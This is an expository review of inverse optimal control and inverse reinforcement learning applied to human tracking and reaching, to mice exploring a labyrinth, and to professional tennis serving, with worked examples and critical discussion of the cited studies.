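The state s and the action a can each be a list of numbers. The matrix F describes how the state changes on its own, and B describes the effect of the action. J is the total cost, in which W weights errors and C weights effort. (Engineers usually write Q and R for W and C, but in reinforcement learning those letters stand for action values and rewards.) If the task has no fixed end, the best controller is a = −L s, where L is a constant gain.

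Suppose the state is the gap between a target and a cursor. At each step a person moves the cursor some distance a towards the target, and the target then makes a small random jump. Each step costs s² + c a², where c is the price of effort. Solving the Bellman equation shows that the person should close a fraction L of the gap at each step:

L = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4c))

If effort is free, L is 1 and the person closes the whole gap at once. If c = 2, the person closes half of it. To answer Kalman's question, we solve the same equation for c:

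c = (1 − L) / L²

Someone who closes a quarter of the gap at each step therefore behaves as if c were 12. If they instead move one and a half times the gap, they always overshoot, and the formula gives c = −0.22. This controller is stable because the gap still tends to shrink, but it can be optimal only for someone who prefers more effort to less.

Kalman showed that, for systems in continuous time with a single control, a stable controller is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if its "return difference" is at least 1 in size at every frequency. Under this condition, feedback never makes the system more sensitive to variations in its components.

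Passing the test does not determine which cost the controller minimises. With three state variables and one control, the controller has three gains, but W has six different entries. Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020), in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, note that the cost is not unique even up to a scale factor. They therefore used optimality only to rule out bad controllers. When they copied a simulated expert from a few noisy demonstrations, ordinary fitting sometimes produced an unstable controller. Requiring the controller to be optimal for some quadratic cost prevented this in every run.

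Obermayer and Muckler (1965) soon applied Kalman's idea to people in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA. From published equations describing how people track a signal by hand, they computed the costs that each set of equations would minimise. For the simplest task, the weight on error relative to effort ranged from about 7 to 507. In eight cases from another source, at least one weight was negative, which would mean that people preferred to make a certain kind of error.

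Obermayer and Muckler did not conclude that people track badly. Most conditions had only one subject, the calculation ignored reaction time, and the published equations left out responses to some rates of change. When Obermayer and Muckler added a moderate response of this kind to one case, all its weights became positive. A negative weight may therefore come from an incomplete description of the person's behaviour.

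### Adding imperfect senses

Kalman's controller sees the state exactly. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem adds a noisy sensation,

oₜ = H sₜ + noise

and assumes that all the noise follows bell curves. The agent has to estimate the state and decide what to do about it. It can solve these two problems separately. A Kalman filter gives the best guess m, and the best action is a = −L m, where L is the same gain as if the agent could see perfectly. Engineers call this the separation principle.

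The observer can't separate the guess from the action so easily, because the cursor's path reflects both. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, developed a method for inferring both from tracking data. Psychophysicists traditionally measure how precisely people perceive things by showing them hundreds of brief stimuli and asking for a yes-or-no or either-or answer to each, which is tedious. Following a target for a few minutes is quicker, but earlier analyses of tracking gave much larger perceptual errors than the traditional tests.

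Straub and Rothkopf suspected that these analyses had mistaken other influences on the hand for poor perception. They compared four models:

| Model | What it assumes | What the observer infers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal observer | The cursor is always at the person's best guess of the target's position | Perceptual uncertainty σ |
| Optimal actor | The person moves the cursor towards the guess, with some random error, and effort is free | σ, uncertainty about the cursor's position σₚ, and action variability σₘ |
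| Bounded actor | Effort also has a cost | The same three, and the control cost c |
| Subjective actor | The person may also be wrong about how the target moves | The same four, and the assumed randomness of the target's position σₛ and velocity σᵥ |

Each model includes the one above it as a special case. For example, if effort did not matter to someone, the estimate of c should be close to zero.

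The firefly method draws random samples to average over the person's possible sensations, but the likelihood can be computed exactly for a linear system with Gaussian noise. Straub and Rothkopf combined the true state and the person's guess of it into one larger linear system. After each recorded position, they updated a Gaussian distribution over the guess and used it to compute the probability of the next position. They then used Bayes' rule to find which parameter values were plausible.

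### How effort can look like poor eyesight

Suppose a person sees the target perfectly but has an effort cost of c = 2, so they close half the gap at each step. The target's random jumps have a standard deviation of 1, and the person's hand adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.71.

The ideal-observer model has no effort cost, so it can explain slow tracking only by supposing that the person distrusts what they see. A Kalman filter tracking this target has a gain K that satisfies

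σ² = (1 − K) / K²

which is the formula for the effort cost with σ² in place of c. A gain of a half therefore implies σ = 1.41. The model also predicts the right amount of jitter, because the filter passes on half of each perceptual error, which again gives a standard deviation of 0.71. The two explanations assign the same probability to every possible recording, so no amount of data of this kind could reveal that the person has perfect eyesight.

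The two causes are usually easier to tell apart. A person who sees imperfectly and also saves effort smooths the target's path twice, once when estimating its position and again when moving the cursor. Varying how blurred the target is also helps, because blur increases perceptual uncertainty but shouldn't make the mouse harder to move.

Straub and Rothkopf checked this by simulating 20 data sets from both the bounded and the subjective actor, with various effort costs and amounts of action variability, and fitting all four models to each. The two models with an effort cost estimated σ close to its true value. The optimal actor overestimated σ, and the ideal observer overestimated it even more because it leaves out both effort cost and action variability.

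They also tested parameter recovery with 200 sets of parameters for the subjective actor. After two minutes of simulated tracking, the 95% credible interval for σ was, on average, 0.8 to 1.3 times the true value. In an earlier simulation study of traditional testing, 800 trials, or about 20 minutes, gave an interval of 0.6 to 1.6 times the true value. Tracking is therefore at least ten times faster if people behave like one of the models.

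### What the tracking data favoured

The main data came from three people who did both a tracking task and a traditional test with the same stimuli. In the tracking task, they used a mouse to follow a blurred blob that moved at random against a noisy background. The blob had six possible widths, and wider blobs had lower contrast. Straub and Rothkopf estimated a separate σ for each width but assumed that the control cost, the action variability and the uncertainty about the cursor were the same for all widths.

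The subjective actor scored best for all three people on the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), a relative of AIC that estimates how well a fitted model would predict new trials. Straub and Rothkopf converted the scores into weights that add up to 1. The subjective actor's weight was above 0.98 for each person, and the ideal observer's was practically zero. The models with no effort cost scored worst. Simulations from the fitted subjective actor also reproduced the way the cursor lagged behind the target better than simulations from the ideal observer, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.61 respectively.

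These margins may be misleading, because the models treat noise as independent from one video frame to the next. Straub and Rothkopf acknowledge that this could inflate the WAIC values but see no reason why it should favour one model over another.

Averaged over the five higher-contrast widths, the ideal observer's estimates of perceptual uncertainty were about 45% higher than the subjective actor's. According to the published figures, the subjective actor's estimates were 2.39 times as large as those from the traditional test, and the ideal observer's were 3.46 times as large. In a later *Correction*, Straub and Rothkopf report that their code multiplied the traditional thresholds by √2 instead of dividing by it, so those thresholds were twice as large as they should have been. If the published ratios predate the correction, they should be about 4.8 and 6.9. In either case, the effort cost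 and the other additions explain only part of the gap between the ideal observer's estimates and those from the traditional test.

The gap was widest for the blob with the lowest contrast. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may stop trying to follow a target they can barely see, or that the visual system combines information over a longer time when contrast is low. They also point out that traditional tests often give different results from one another.

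The fitted models suggest that two of the three participants assumed the blob's velocity carried over from one moment to the next, although its movements were completely random. Such a belief would make someone overshoot when the blob changed direction. But the models don't include the hand's own momentum, which could also cause overshooting. An experimenter could test the inference by giving the blob a velocity that does persist and checking whether the inferred belief changes to match.

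Straub and Rothkopf applied the four models to two other data sets. In the first, three people followed a target with a finger, and the target moved more erratically in some blocks than in others. The subjective actor model performed best for two people and the bounded actor model for the third. When the researchers fitted the models to four of the five conditions and predicted the fifth, the subjective actor model again performed best. It also performed best on the second data set, in which one person, two monkeys and a marmoset followed a pattern of optic flow with their eyes. So there is good evidence that effort matters in tracking, and somewhat weaker evidence that people misjudge how the target moves.

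### Reaching for a bar

Straub and Rothkopf used one effort cost, which increases with the square of the control signal. Researchers who study reaching have proposed many others, but most of them predict nearly the same movement when someone reaches for a point. The hand follows an almost straight path, speeding up and then slowing down, whether the person is minimising jerkiness or changes in muscle force.

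Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, replaced the target point with a vertical bar 2.5 metres tall. Twenty people looked at the bar, closed their eyes and quickly touched it with a fingertip. They could touch it at any height, so the movements predicted by different costs could differ more. Each person made 20 reaches from each of five starting postures, for 2,000 reaches in all. Most people consistently touched the same part of the bar from a given posture.

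The researchers considered eight costs from earlier work. The table's last column shows how closely each one, used alone, predicted the finger's path.

| Cost | What it penalises | Fit to the finger's path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angle acceleration | Acceleration of the joints | Good |
| Angle jerk | Sudden changes in the joints' acceleration | Good |
| Energy | Mechanical work done by the joints, whether positive or negative | Good |
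| Geodesic | Length of the movement, measured using kinetic energy | Moderate |
| Hand jerk | Sudden changes in the hand's acceleration | Moderate |
| Torque change | Rapid changes in the turning forces at the joints | Poor |
| Effort | Nerve signals to the muscles | Poor |
| Torque | Size of the turning forces at the joints | Very poor |

Berret and colleagues also allowed any weighted sum of the eight, C = Σᵢ αᵢCᵢ, with no negative weights. To find the weights, they used a two-level optimisation, which has the same structure as Rust's nested algorithm:

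1. Choose trial weights α.
2. For each of the five postures, compute the arm movement that reaches the bar at the lowest total cost (the inner level).
3. Measure how far these movements are from the person's average movements, comparing both the position and the curvature of the finger's path.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce this distance and repeat (the outer level).

The inner level modelled the arm as two rigid segments moving in a vertical plane, with realistic masses and gravity. Each evaluation could take minutes, and the study required solving the inner problem about 10,000 times. The outer level had no reliable gradient, so the researchers used a search method that doesn't need one. They repeated the search from different starting weights and got similar results.

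This procedure selects the cost whose best movement is closest to the average movement, without computing a likelihood, so the answer could depend on how the observer measures closeness. Berret and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second measure, which gives less weight to features that vary from one reach to the next, and reached the same conclusion.

### A mixture of energy and smoothness

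For 15 of the 20 people, the best cost was essentially a mixture of energy and joint smoothness (low acceleration or jerk at the joints). On average, energy made up about 40% of the total cost and joint smoothness about 35%. These shares are more informative than the weights because the eight costs have different units. For example, the geodesic cost had a sizeable weight for the most typical participant but contributed less than 1% of the total.

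The distance between predicted and measured movements averaged 3.6 centimetres across the 20 participants. Unlike the others, two participants touched widely different parts of the bar on different reaches. The method found no energy cost for either, which makes sense because some of those reaches must have used more energy than necessary.

The best evidence for a mixture is the shape of the movements. Starting from two of the postures, people moved the finger along a slightly concave path. Joint smoothness alone predicts a strongly convex path, and energy alone predicts one that is too concave. A mixture predicts roughly the right curve. It also predicts how the shoulder and elbow move together better than either cost does alone. Smoothness alone predicts that the two joints turn in exact proportion, while energy alone tends to keep one joint still.

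The mixture was not the most accurate on every measure. It missed the average point of contact by about 8 centimetres, compared with 5 for joint smoothness alone and 11 for energy alone. The comparison also favours the mixture, because each single cost is a special case of the weighted sum. Berret and colleagues reduced this advantage in their final comparison by using one 10-to-1 ratio of energy to joint acceleration for everyone. But they had chosen that ratio from the same reaches, and they did not test the weights on postures left out of the fitting.

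A later study of arm movements, *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, found less need for a mixture. Its composite cost predicted hand position with an average error of 5.5 centimetres. A purely kinematic cost, which depends only on the movement and not on forces, had an error of 6.2 centimetres, which was not significantly different. An energy cost alone had an error of 15.5 centimetres. Both studies therefore support smoothness, but the evidence for adding energy comes mostly from the reaches to the bar. Several of the researchers had already argued for an energy cost in *The Inactivation Principle*, but they also found in the 2011 study that energy alone was not enough.

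Another reason the exact weights are uncertain is that the total cost of a reach stays within 10% of its minimum over part of the bar. People can vary where they touch the bar with little increase in total cost, so the point of contact is only weak evidence about the weights. The best weights might also change with the starting posture.

Berret and colleagues recognise that a theory which lets the brain combine any costs in any proportions could explain almost any movement. They tried to limit this freedom by using only costs with a physical interpretation and by proposing that the brain combines them because saving energy prevents fatigue and smooth movements protect the joints and muscles. They also speculate that the brainstem and spinal cord regulate these costs, but the movements alone can't confirm this. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) note in *Embodied sensorimotor control* that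 such models can reproduce the path of a limb but do not predict how groups of neurons produce it.

### Noisy measurements

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true answer as the amount of data grows. Errors in the observer's measurements can prevent this, even when the agent is optimal and the observer has the right model class.

The person with an effort cost of c = 2 again closes half the gap between cursor and target, this time with a steady hand, and the gap has a variance of 1.33. If the observer records each movement exactly but measures the gap with a random error whose variance is 0.33, a line fitted to movements against measured gaps will have a slope of 0.4 instead of 0.5, because some of the variation in the measured gap is measurement error. The observer will conclude that c = 3.75, and more data will make this estimate more precise without correcting it. An observer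 who knows the variance of the measurement error can correct the slope to 0.5 by subtracting that variance from the variance of the measured gaps.

Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, extended this kind of correction to nonlinear systems. They first estimate averages of the true states and actions, and of their powers and products, by combining the noisy record with the known error distribution and the dynamics. They then look for a cost function ℓ and a value function V (here the lowest expected future cost from each state) that satisfy

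ℓ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s) ≥ 0 for every state and action

with an average of exactly zero over the agent's own states and actions. The inequality means that no action can lead to a lower cost than V allows, and the zero average means that the agent's actions achieve that cost. Both conditions are linear in the unknown functions. After approximating the functions with polynomials, Wang and colleagues get a convex problem, in which a search cannot get stuck at a false optimum. The method also avoids solving the agent's problem again for every trial cost, as Berret and colleagues had to do.

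Wang and colleagues prove that the method is consistent. Their earlier *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) required noise-free observations and excluded systems with deterministic dynamics. The proof still needs strong assumptions. The cost must be a weighted sum of known functions, the observer must know the distribution of the measurement errors, and the record must cover every part of the state space that matters under the agent's policy. The agent must also see the true state. The method would therefore correct for errors made by a camera filming a person, but not for the person's own blurred vision, which Straub and Rothkopf wanted to measure. Wang and colleagues tested the method only on numerical examples.

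### Records without the actions

In a tracking experiment, the researcher knows how the cursor responds to the mouse, but neuroscientists who record brain activity usually know neither the system's dynamics nor the signals that control it. In *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations*, Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues (2025) examined what an observer can infer from noisy, partial measurements of the state alone. They assumed linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

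When the task has no fixed end, such measurements reveal only the closed-loop dynamics, F − BL, which combine the system's own behaviour with the agent's control. In the cursor example, an observer who sees the gap halve at each step can't tell whether the person is closing half of it or whether it would have halved with nobody touching the mouse. In the first case, c = 2. In the second, the person is doing nothing, perhaps because the cost of effort is extremely high. To recover the system's own dynamics from the closed loop, the observer must already know the costs and the effect of the actions.

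Geadah and colleagues describe two ways to get more information: recording the control signals, even partially and with noise, and studying a task with a known end. The second works because an optimal agent puts in less effort when there is little time left to benefit from it. With c = 2, the person closes half the gap at each step early in the task, but 45% at the second-to-last step and 33% at the last, whereas a gap that shrank by itself would keep halving until the end.

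## Mice in a maze: constant rewards against changing rewards

The tracking and reaching studies assumed that a person's costs stay fixed throughout the session. An animal left free for a night may look for water, wander and then go home, and a method that infers one reward function will blend these aims. Most work on this problem uses the mouse recordings that Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) published in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*.

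### The labyrinth

The maze is a branching tree of corridors with 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends, or 127 nodes in all. A tunnel connects it to a home cage. Each of 20 mice could come and go in the dark for 7 hours while an infrared camera filmed the maze from below. Ten had gone without water for up to 24 hours. For them, a port in one dead end released a drop of water when poked, then nothing for the next 90 seconds. The other ten had food and water in the cage and got nothing from the port. One of these barely entered the maze, so the researchers excluded it from the analysis.

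A mouse in the maze made about 2,000 decisions an hour. The thirsty mice learned the six correct turns from the entrance to the port after about ten drinks. Late in the night, about 75% of their runs to the port contained no wrong turn, and the fastest took two seconds. Yet they spent only 16% of their time in the maze drinking or on a direct path to the port or the exit. Rosenberg and colleagues classed the other 84% as exploring. For the mice that were not thirsty, exploring took up 95% of the time.

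### Why one reward map fits poorly

The simplest reward structure is a fixed map r(s), which gives each node a constant reward. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning turns this map into a single policy, so the mouse must have the same probability of each turn whenever it reaches a given junction. But a mouse that runs to the port and back passes the same six junctions in both directions. A single policy fits these trips best by giving each direction a probability of one half, so it assigns the round trip a probability of 1 in 4,096, even if the mouse completes it without error many times a night. If the port is the most rewarding node, the best plan under a fixed map is also to go there and stay, so the mouse has no reason to leave.

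### Maps whose weights drift

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward change gradually. It is a weighted sum of K fixed maps uₖ:

rₜ(s) = Σₖ αₖ(t) uₖ(s)

αₖ(t) = αₖ(t − 1) + εₖ, where εₖ ~ N(0, σ²)

The weights α follow a random walk with a small σ, so they change slowly. A separate reward for each of 127 nodes at each of 20 time steps would require 2,540 numbers, but two maps and their weights require only 294. The policy at each time step comes from the soft Bellman equation, which treats that step's rewards as permanent.

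To fit the model, the researchers alternated between improving the maps by gradient ascent with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the maps fixed. They chose K, σ and the discount factor by how well the model predicted trips left out of the fit. They used 200 trips by thirsty mice and 207 by the other mice, which a clustering algorithm had picked out as similar.

For the thirsty mice, the held-out score levelled off at two reward maps, and a third repeated one of the first two. The two maps predicted behaviour much better than fixed-reward methods did. One map has a high reward at the port and the other at the entrance. The port is more rewarding at first, but the entrance becomes more rewarding about 6 seconds into the trip, a change that Ashwood and colleagues attribute to satiation and fatigue.

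The gradual change may come from averaging, because all 200 trips share the same weights at each second. If every mouse switched abruptly on reaching the port, but at different times, the fitted weights would still change smoothly.

### Hidden modes that switch

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume instead that the mouse is always in one of K hidden modes z, each with its own reward function. A Markov chain governs the switches:

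reward at time t = r_z(s, a), with z = zₜ

P(zₜ₊₁ = j | zₜ = i) = Λᵢⱼ

They fit the model by expectation-maximisation, as Wu and colleagues did for the two boxes, but here the missing information is the mode rather than the animal's belief. If a mouse in water mode turns towards the port 90% of the time at some junction, and a mouse in home mode does so 10% of the time, each turn towards the port there multiplies the odds of water mode by nine. Once the algorithm has a probability for each mode at each step, it estimates each mode's reward from the steps that probably belong to that mode.

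This method predicted held-out trips better than drifting weights did, for both groups of mice. Zhu and colleagues concluded that a mouse's intentions change in steps, but other differences between the methods could also explain the result. Zhu and colleagues' rewards can differ for each action at a node, whereas Ashwood and colleagues' depend only on the node, and the two methods solve the inference problem differently. In a simulated grid, Zhu and colleagues' method did better even with only one intention, when neither method's rewards could change.

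In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) defend gradual change by arguing that movements such as grooming and turning can overlap, so giving each moment a single label creates artificial boundaries. But even they assume that the mouse in the maze switches between strategies with separate rewards.

### Rewards that depend on recent history

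In the models so far, a switch is equally likely anywhere in the maze. SWIRL, the method of Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, lets both the switches and the rewards depend on where the mouse has been:

P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, sₜ)

reward at time t = r_z(sₜ, sₜ₋₁), with z = zₜ

Ke and colleagues cut the thirsty mice's records into 238 stretches of 500 steps, without selecting similar trips. They fitted SWIRL to 80% of the stretches by expectation-maximisation and tested it on the rest. Of the four versions they compared, the one with both kinds of dependence scored best. It divided the behaviour into water, home and explore modes. In explore mode, the inferred reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.7 for arriving at the port, 0.4 for staying there and 1.0 for leaving. The researchers point out that this is consistent with the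 port giving no water for 90 seconds after a drink.

Remembering one previous node may still be too little for an animal whose thirst or tiredness builds up over a long time. But remembering more nodes quickly increases the number of states, since two already turn 127 states into 16,129. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the Markov chain with a small recurrent neural network, which summarises the whole trip so far and gives each mode a weight. The paper tests this on a simulated agent whose chance of giving up on its goal rose by 15 percentage points each time it hit a barrier, and the inferred modes followed the hidden count of hits. On the mouse data, it reports a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65 per step with three modes, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL.

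That comparison may be too favourable to the network. In the maze, the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse takes at that step, and the resulting weights are used to calculate the probability of that same action. With four modes and four actions, a network could in principle assign each action to a mode that always takes it and score perfectly without predicting anything. Sheng and colleagues penalise rapid switching in the maze, which reduces this problem but does not rule it out. SWIRL weighs its modes using only earlier steps.

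### How many modes?

Sheng and colleagues also report held-out scores for different numbers of modes. The last column converts each score into the typical probability the model assigned to the mouse's actual move.

| Modes | Held-out log-likelihood per step | Typical probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.871 | 0.42 |
| 2 | −0.760 | 0.47 |
| 3 | −0.646 | 0.52 |
| 4 | −0.587 | 0.56 |
| 5 | −0.546 | 0.58 |
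| 6 | −0.521 | 0.59 |

They chose three modes, saying that the score levels off from four modes onwards, but it is still rising at six. SWIRL's score rose up to four modes, but Ke and colleagues also chose three because the fourth only split exploration into two similar maps. Zhu and colleagues used BIC, which was best with two modes for each group of mice.

As in the café example, the model that BIC selects depends on the amount of data. In the model of Zhu and colleagues, each extra mode adds a reward for each of 4 actions at 127 nodes, or 508 parameters. With the roughly 4,000 decisions in the selected trips, BIC favours an extra mode only if it improves the log-likelihood by at least about 0.53 per decision. With the 119,000 steps that Ke and colleagues used, the threshold falls to 0.025. At that lower threshold, the gains in the table would justify five modes, and the sixth would be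 borderline.

Neither score determines the number of modes, so the researchers chose modes they could name. Zhu and colleagues defend this approach on the grounds that it lets researchers choose how detailed a description they want. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises methods that fix the number in advance and learn the groups and the rewards together. It instead groups trajectories by similarity, then infers the rewards.

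### Would a model without rewards do as well?

A good score doesn't show that the mouse was pursuing the inferred rewards. If every step from one node to the next can have its own reward, then for any policy there is a reward function that reproduces it exactly. We can set the reward for each step to the logarithm of the probability that the mouse takes it. The soft Bellman equation then gives every node a value of zero, and softmax choice (with τ = 1) returns the same probabilities. SWIRL's two-node rewards allow this, and so do the rewards that Zhu, Sheng and their colleagues assign to each action. Within a mode, these models can therefore fit a mouse that follows fixed habits just as closely as one that plans.

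The mice do have strong habits. Rosenberg and colleagues found that they prefer to continue through a junction rather than turn back, and to alternate left and right turns. A simulated mouse with four such biases and no goal searched the maze about 87% as efficiently as a real one. Habits may also explain why SWIRL's score improved further when the reward depended on three or four nodes. With a two-node reward, the best move depends only on the current node and the mode, so the policy within a mode can't include a reluctance to turn back, as it can with three nodes. Ke and colleagues suggest instead that a mouse relies on a longer history because it doesn't know the whole maze.

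Rosenberg and colleagues also predicted the mice's moves with Markov chains, which count what a mouse did after each recent sequence of nodes. When thirsty mice were exploring, the uncertainty about their next move at a junction was 1.216 bits, compared with 1.585 bits for a random choice among three corridors. These figures can be roughly converted to the scale of the table. In a random walk through this maze, a quarter of the steps start at dead ends, where the mouse can only turn back. If the same holds for the mice, the Markov chains would score about −0.63 per step and random choice about −0.82. By this estimate, a single reward map predicts about as well as random choice among the open corridors, and three modes predict about as well as the Markov chains, which use no rewards. The comparison is imprecise because the Markov chains covered only exploration, the least predictable part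 of the behaviour. The papers on changing rewards compare their models with random choice and with other reward models, so a direct test against the Markov chains would be useful.

Brain recordings provide a check independent of prediction scores. Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to the behaviour of mice wandering in an empty arena while researchers measured dopamine, a chemical that carries reward-related signals. The inferred rewards correlated with dopamine at 0.48 and 0.40 in two of the five modes, but at only 0.04 to 0.27 in the other three. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.3 on data from the same experiment. The inferred rewards therefore seem to capture part of the dopamine signal, but not all of it.

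### Thirsty and non-thirsty mice

The inferred maps differ between the two groups as one would expect. For the mice that were not thirsty, Ashwood and colleagues found a home map and an "explore" map. The explore map has rewards at many nodes, with a very low value at the entrance and a high value at a nearby node. The port was worth no more to these mice than an average node. Zhu and colleagues found "thirsty" and "tired" modes in the thirsty mice, and "exploring" and "tired" modes in the others.

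The second group was not thirsty and its port gave no water, so either condition could explain the difference between the groups. To separate the two causes, an experimenter would need to test thirsty mice with a dry port and non-thirsty mice with a working one.

The selection of trips also affected the maps. Ashwood and colleagues found no explore map for the thirsty mice, although these mice spent most of their time in the maze exploring. The 200 selected trips were less than a fifth of the total, and clustering favours trips that resemble one another. SWIRL used the unselected records and found an explore mode.

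The "tired" label fits poorly with what Rosenberg and colleagues observed. If mice went home because they were getting tired, they should become more likely to leave the longer they had been in the maze, but they left at a nearly constant rate. They were also most likely to re-enter the maze immediately after returning to the cage. The rising value of home may instead come from studying completed trips of similar length, because mice on those trips must head home in the last seconds, whatever their reason.

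### A change of goal or an omitted state?

A reward that seems to change may be a constant reward that depends on something missing from the model. Thirst is the obvious candidate. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) gives the standard formula for rewards of this kind:

rₜ₊₁ = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

D is the drive, which measures how far the body is from its ideal state, and β is a constant. The value of a drink can change even though the rule stays the same. If D is the square of the water deficit and a mouse is 50 drops short, the first drop is worth 99β and the second 97β. If thirst faded in this way, the mice should have collected water less often as the night went on, but Rosenberg and colleagues found that their rate of drinking rose as they learned the route and then settled. A 2% fall in value also can't explain why a mouse leaves just after drinking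 one drop.

The port's 90-second pause explains that better. The mouse can't see whether the port is ready, so its problem resembles the one at the two food boxes, where an agent's belief that there is food drops to zero after each press and then recovers. Such a mouse could want water all night and still leave the port after each drink. But many of the later runs to the port came before the pause ended and earned nothing, so the mice either kept track of the pause poorly or didn't mind a wasted trip.

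An experimenter could test this by removing the pause. A mouse that leaves because the port is empty should then stay and drink until it is no longer thirsty, while one whose goal has switched should still leave after about one drop. To test whether thirst matters, the experimenter could keep the pause and make the drops larger. If it does, the mouse should return less often.

An observer could answer part of the question with existing data by keeping the reward constant and adding the time since the last drink to the state. This time would be divided into nine steps of 10 seconds, plus one for a port that is ready again. With ten levels of thirst as well, the model would have 12,700 states, fewer than SWIRL already handles. If it predicted new stretches of behaviour as well as models with hidden modes do, there would be little reason to say that the mouse's goals had changed. None of the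 four studies that infer changing rewards in this maze reports such a fit.

Exploring may depend on another omitted state, the mouse's knowledge of the maze. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) studied mice in a labyrinth that can be rearranged. Their modelling suggests that much of the learning happens before the first reward, as the animal builds a model of its surroundings. If mice explore to learn the layout, they should explore more after a rearrangement and less as the new layout becomes familiar. The original maze never changed, yet the thirsty mice still spent 75% of their time in it exploring by the end of the night, down from 92% at the start, so they were probably not exploring only to learn the layout. They may also have been checking for new food or danger, which a mouse has reason to do even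 in a maze it knows well.

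## Professional tennis serves: inferring beliefs when the reward is known

Researchers have to infer whether a mouse in a maze wants water, rest or a look around, but they know that a professional tennis player wants to win. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) therefore fixed the reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and instead inferred what the world's best servers believed about their chances. John Rust, who also studied Zurcher's buses, was one of the researchers.

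### The server's decision

One player serves throughout a game, and he wins it once he has at least four points and a lead of two. He starts each point with a first serve. If it misses (a fault), he gets a second, and if that misses too, he loses the point. His action is the direction of the serve: to the receiver's left, right, or body.

The state includes the score and whether this is a first or second serve, which gives 36 combinations. It also includes the directions of the last two first serves, which Anderson and colleagues call "muscle memory" because repeating a recent serve may make it more accurate, or easier to return. There are 298 possible states. In each state, a serve in a given direction has a probability of landing in and, if it does, a probability that the server wins the rally.

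The data come from the Match Charting Project, whose volunteers record professional matches shot by shot. Anderson and colleagues focused on six former world number ones (Federer, Nadal, Djokovic, Murray, Sampras and Agassi) in ten pairings of server and receiver on hard courts, with 1,050 to 2,372 serves per pairing.

### Working backwards from the end of a game

Let W(x, d) be the server's chance of winning the game if he serves in direction d in state x and chooses the best direction from then on. For a first serve,

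W(x, d) = P(in) [P(win) W(point won) + (1 − P(win)) W(point lost)] + (1 − P(in)) W(second serve)

A missed second serve loses the point, so W(point lost) replaces W(second serve) at the end. The best strategy always picks the direction with the highest W. Reward comes only when the game ends and is not discounted, so this is the Bellman equation with the chance of winning as the value.

The calculation starts at the end of the game, where W is 1 or 0. The score can return to deuce (40–40) any number of times, so the game has no fixed last point. Anderson and colleagues therefore simultaneously solve the equations for deuce and the scores that follow it, then step back through the earlier scores to 0–0.

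Suppose a wide serve lands in 60% of the time and wins 75% of the points when it does, while a body serve lands in 75% of the time and wins 62%. The body serve is slightly more likely to land in and win the point (46.5% against 45%). But a server who misses still has a second serve, and if that wins the point 55% of the time, the wide serve wins 67% of points overall and the body serve only 60%. The difference grows over a game. A server who wins 67% of points wins 86% of games, compared with 74% for one who wins 60% of points.

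### Were the servers optimal?

If a server varies his serve direction and his mixture is a best response to his opponent, every direction he uses must give him the same chance of winning. Otherwise he would gain by using the better one more often. When each player's mixture is a best response to the other's, game theorists call the pair a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium.

Anderson and colleagues rejected equal chances of winning the point for nine of the ten pairings. In a cautious version of the test for the whole game, limited to six scores, they rejected equality for six of the ten pairings. They then computed each server's best strategy, holding the receiver's behaviour fixed, and compared it with how he actually served. The table gives the estimated percentage of games won. The middle columns are for servers who know the true probabilities but try to win only the current serve or point.

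| Server and receiver | Actual serving | Best for each serve | Best for each point | Best for the whole game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federer to Nadal | 82.9 | 85.6 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| Nadal to Federer | 80.7 | 84.0 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Federer to Djokovic | 81.8 | 82.3 | 87.0 | 87.7 |
| Djokovic to Federer | 78.1 | 85.0 | 86.3 | 86.9 |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71.2 | 85.5 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 84.8 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 93.7 |
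| Djokovic to Murray | 79.2 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| Murray to Djokovic | 71.7 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 86.9 |
| Sampras to Agassi | 86.6 | 94.2 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| Agassi to Sampras | 85.9 | 91.2 | 93.5 | 93.6 |

On average, the best strategy raises the share of games won from 80% to 90%. The improvement is statistically significant for all ten pairings, and for all 99 combinations of server, receiver and surface in a wider sample that includes women. The strategies are simple. For example, Djokovic should generally aim his first serves at Nadal's backhand, but in the records he sent about as many to the forehand.

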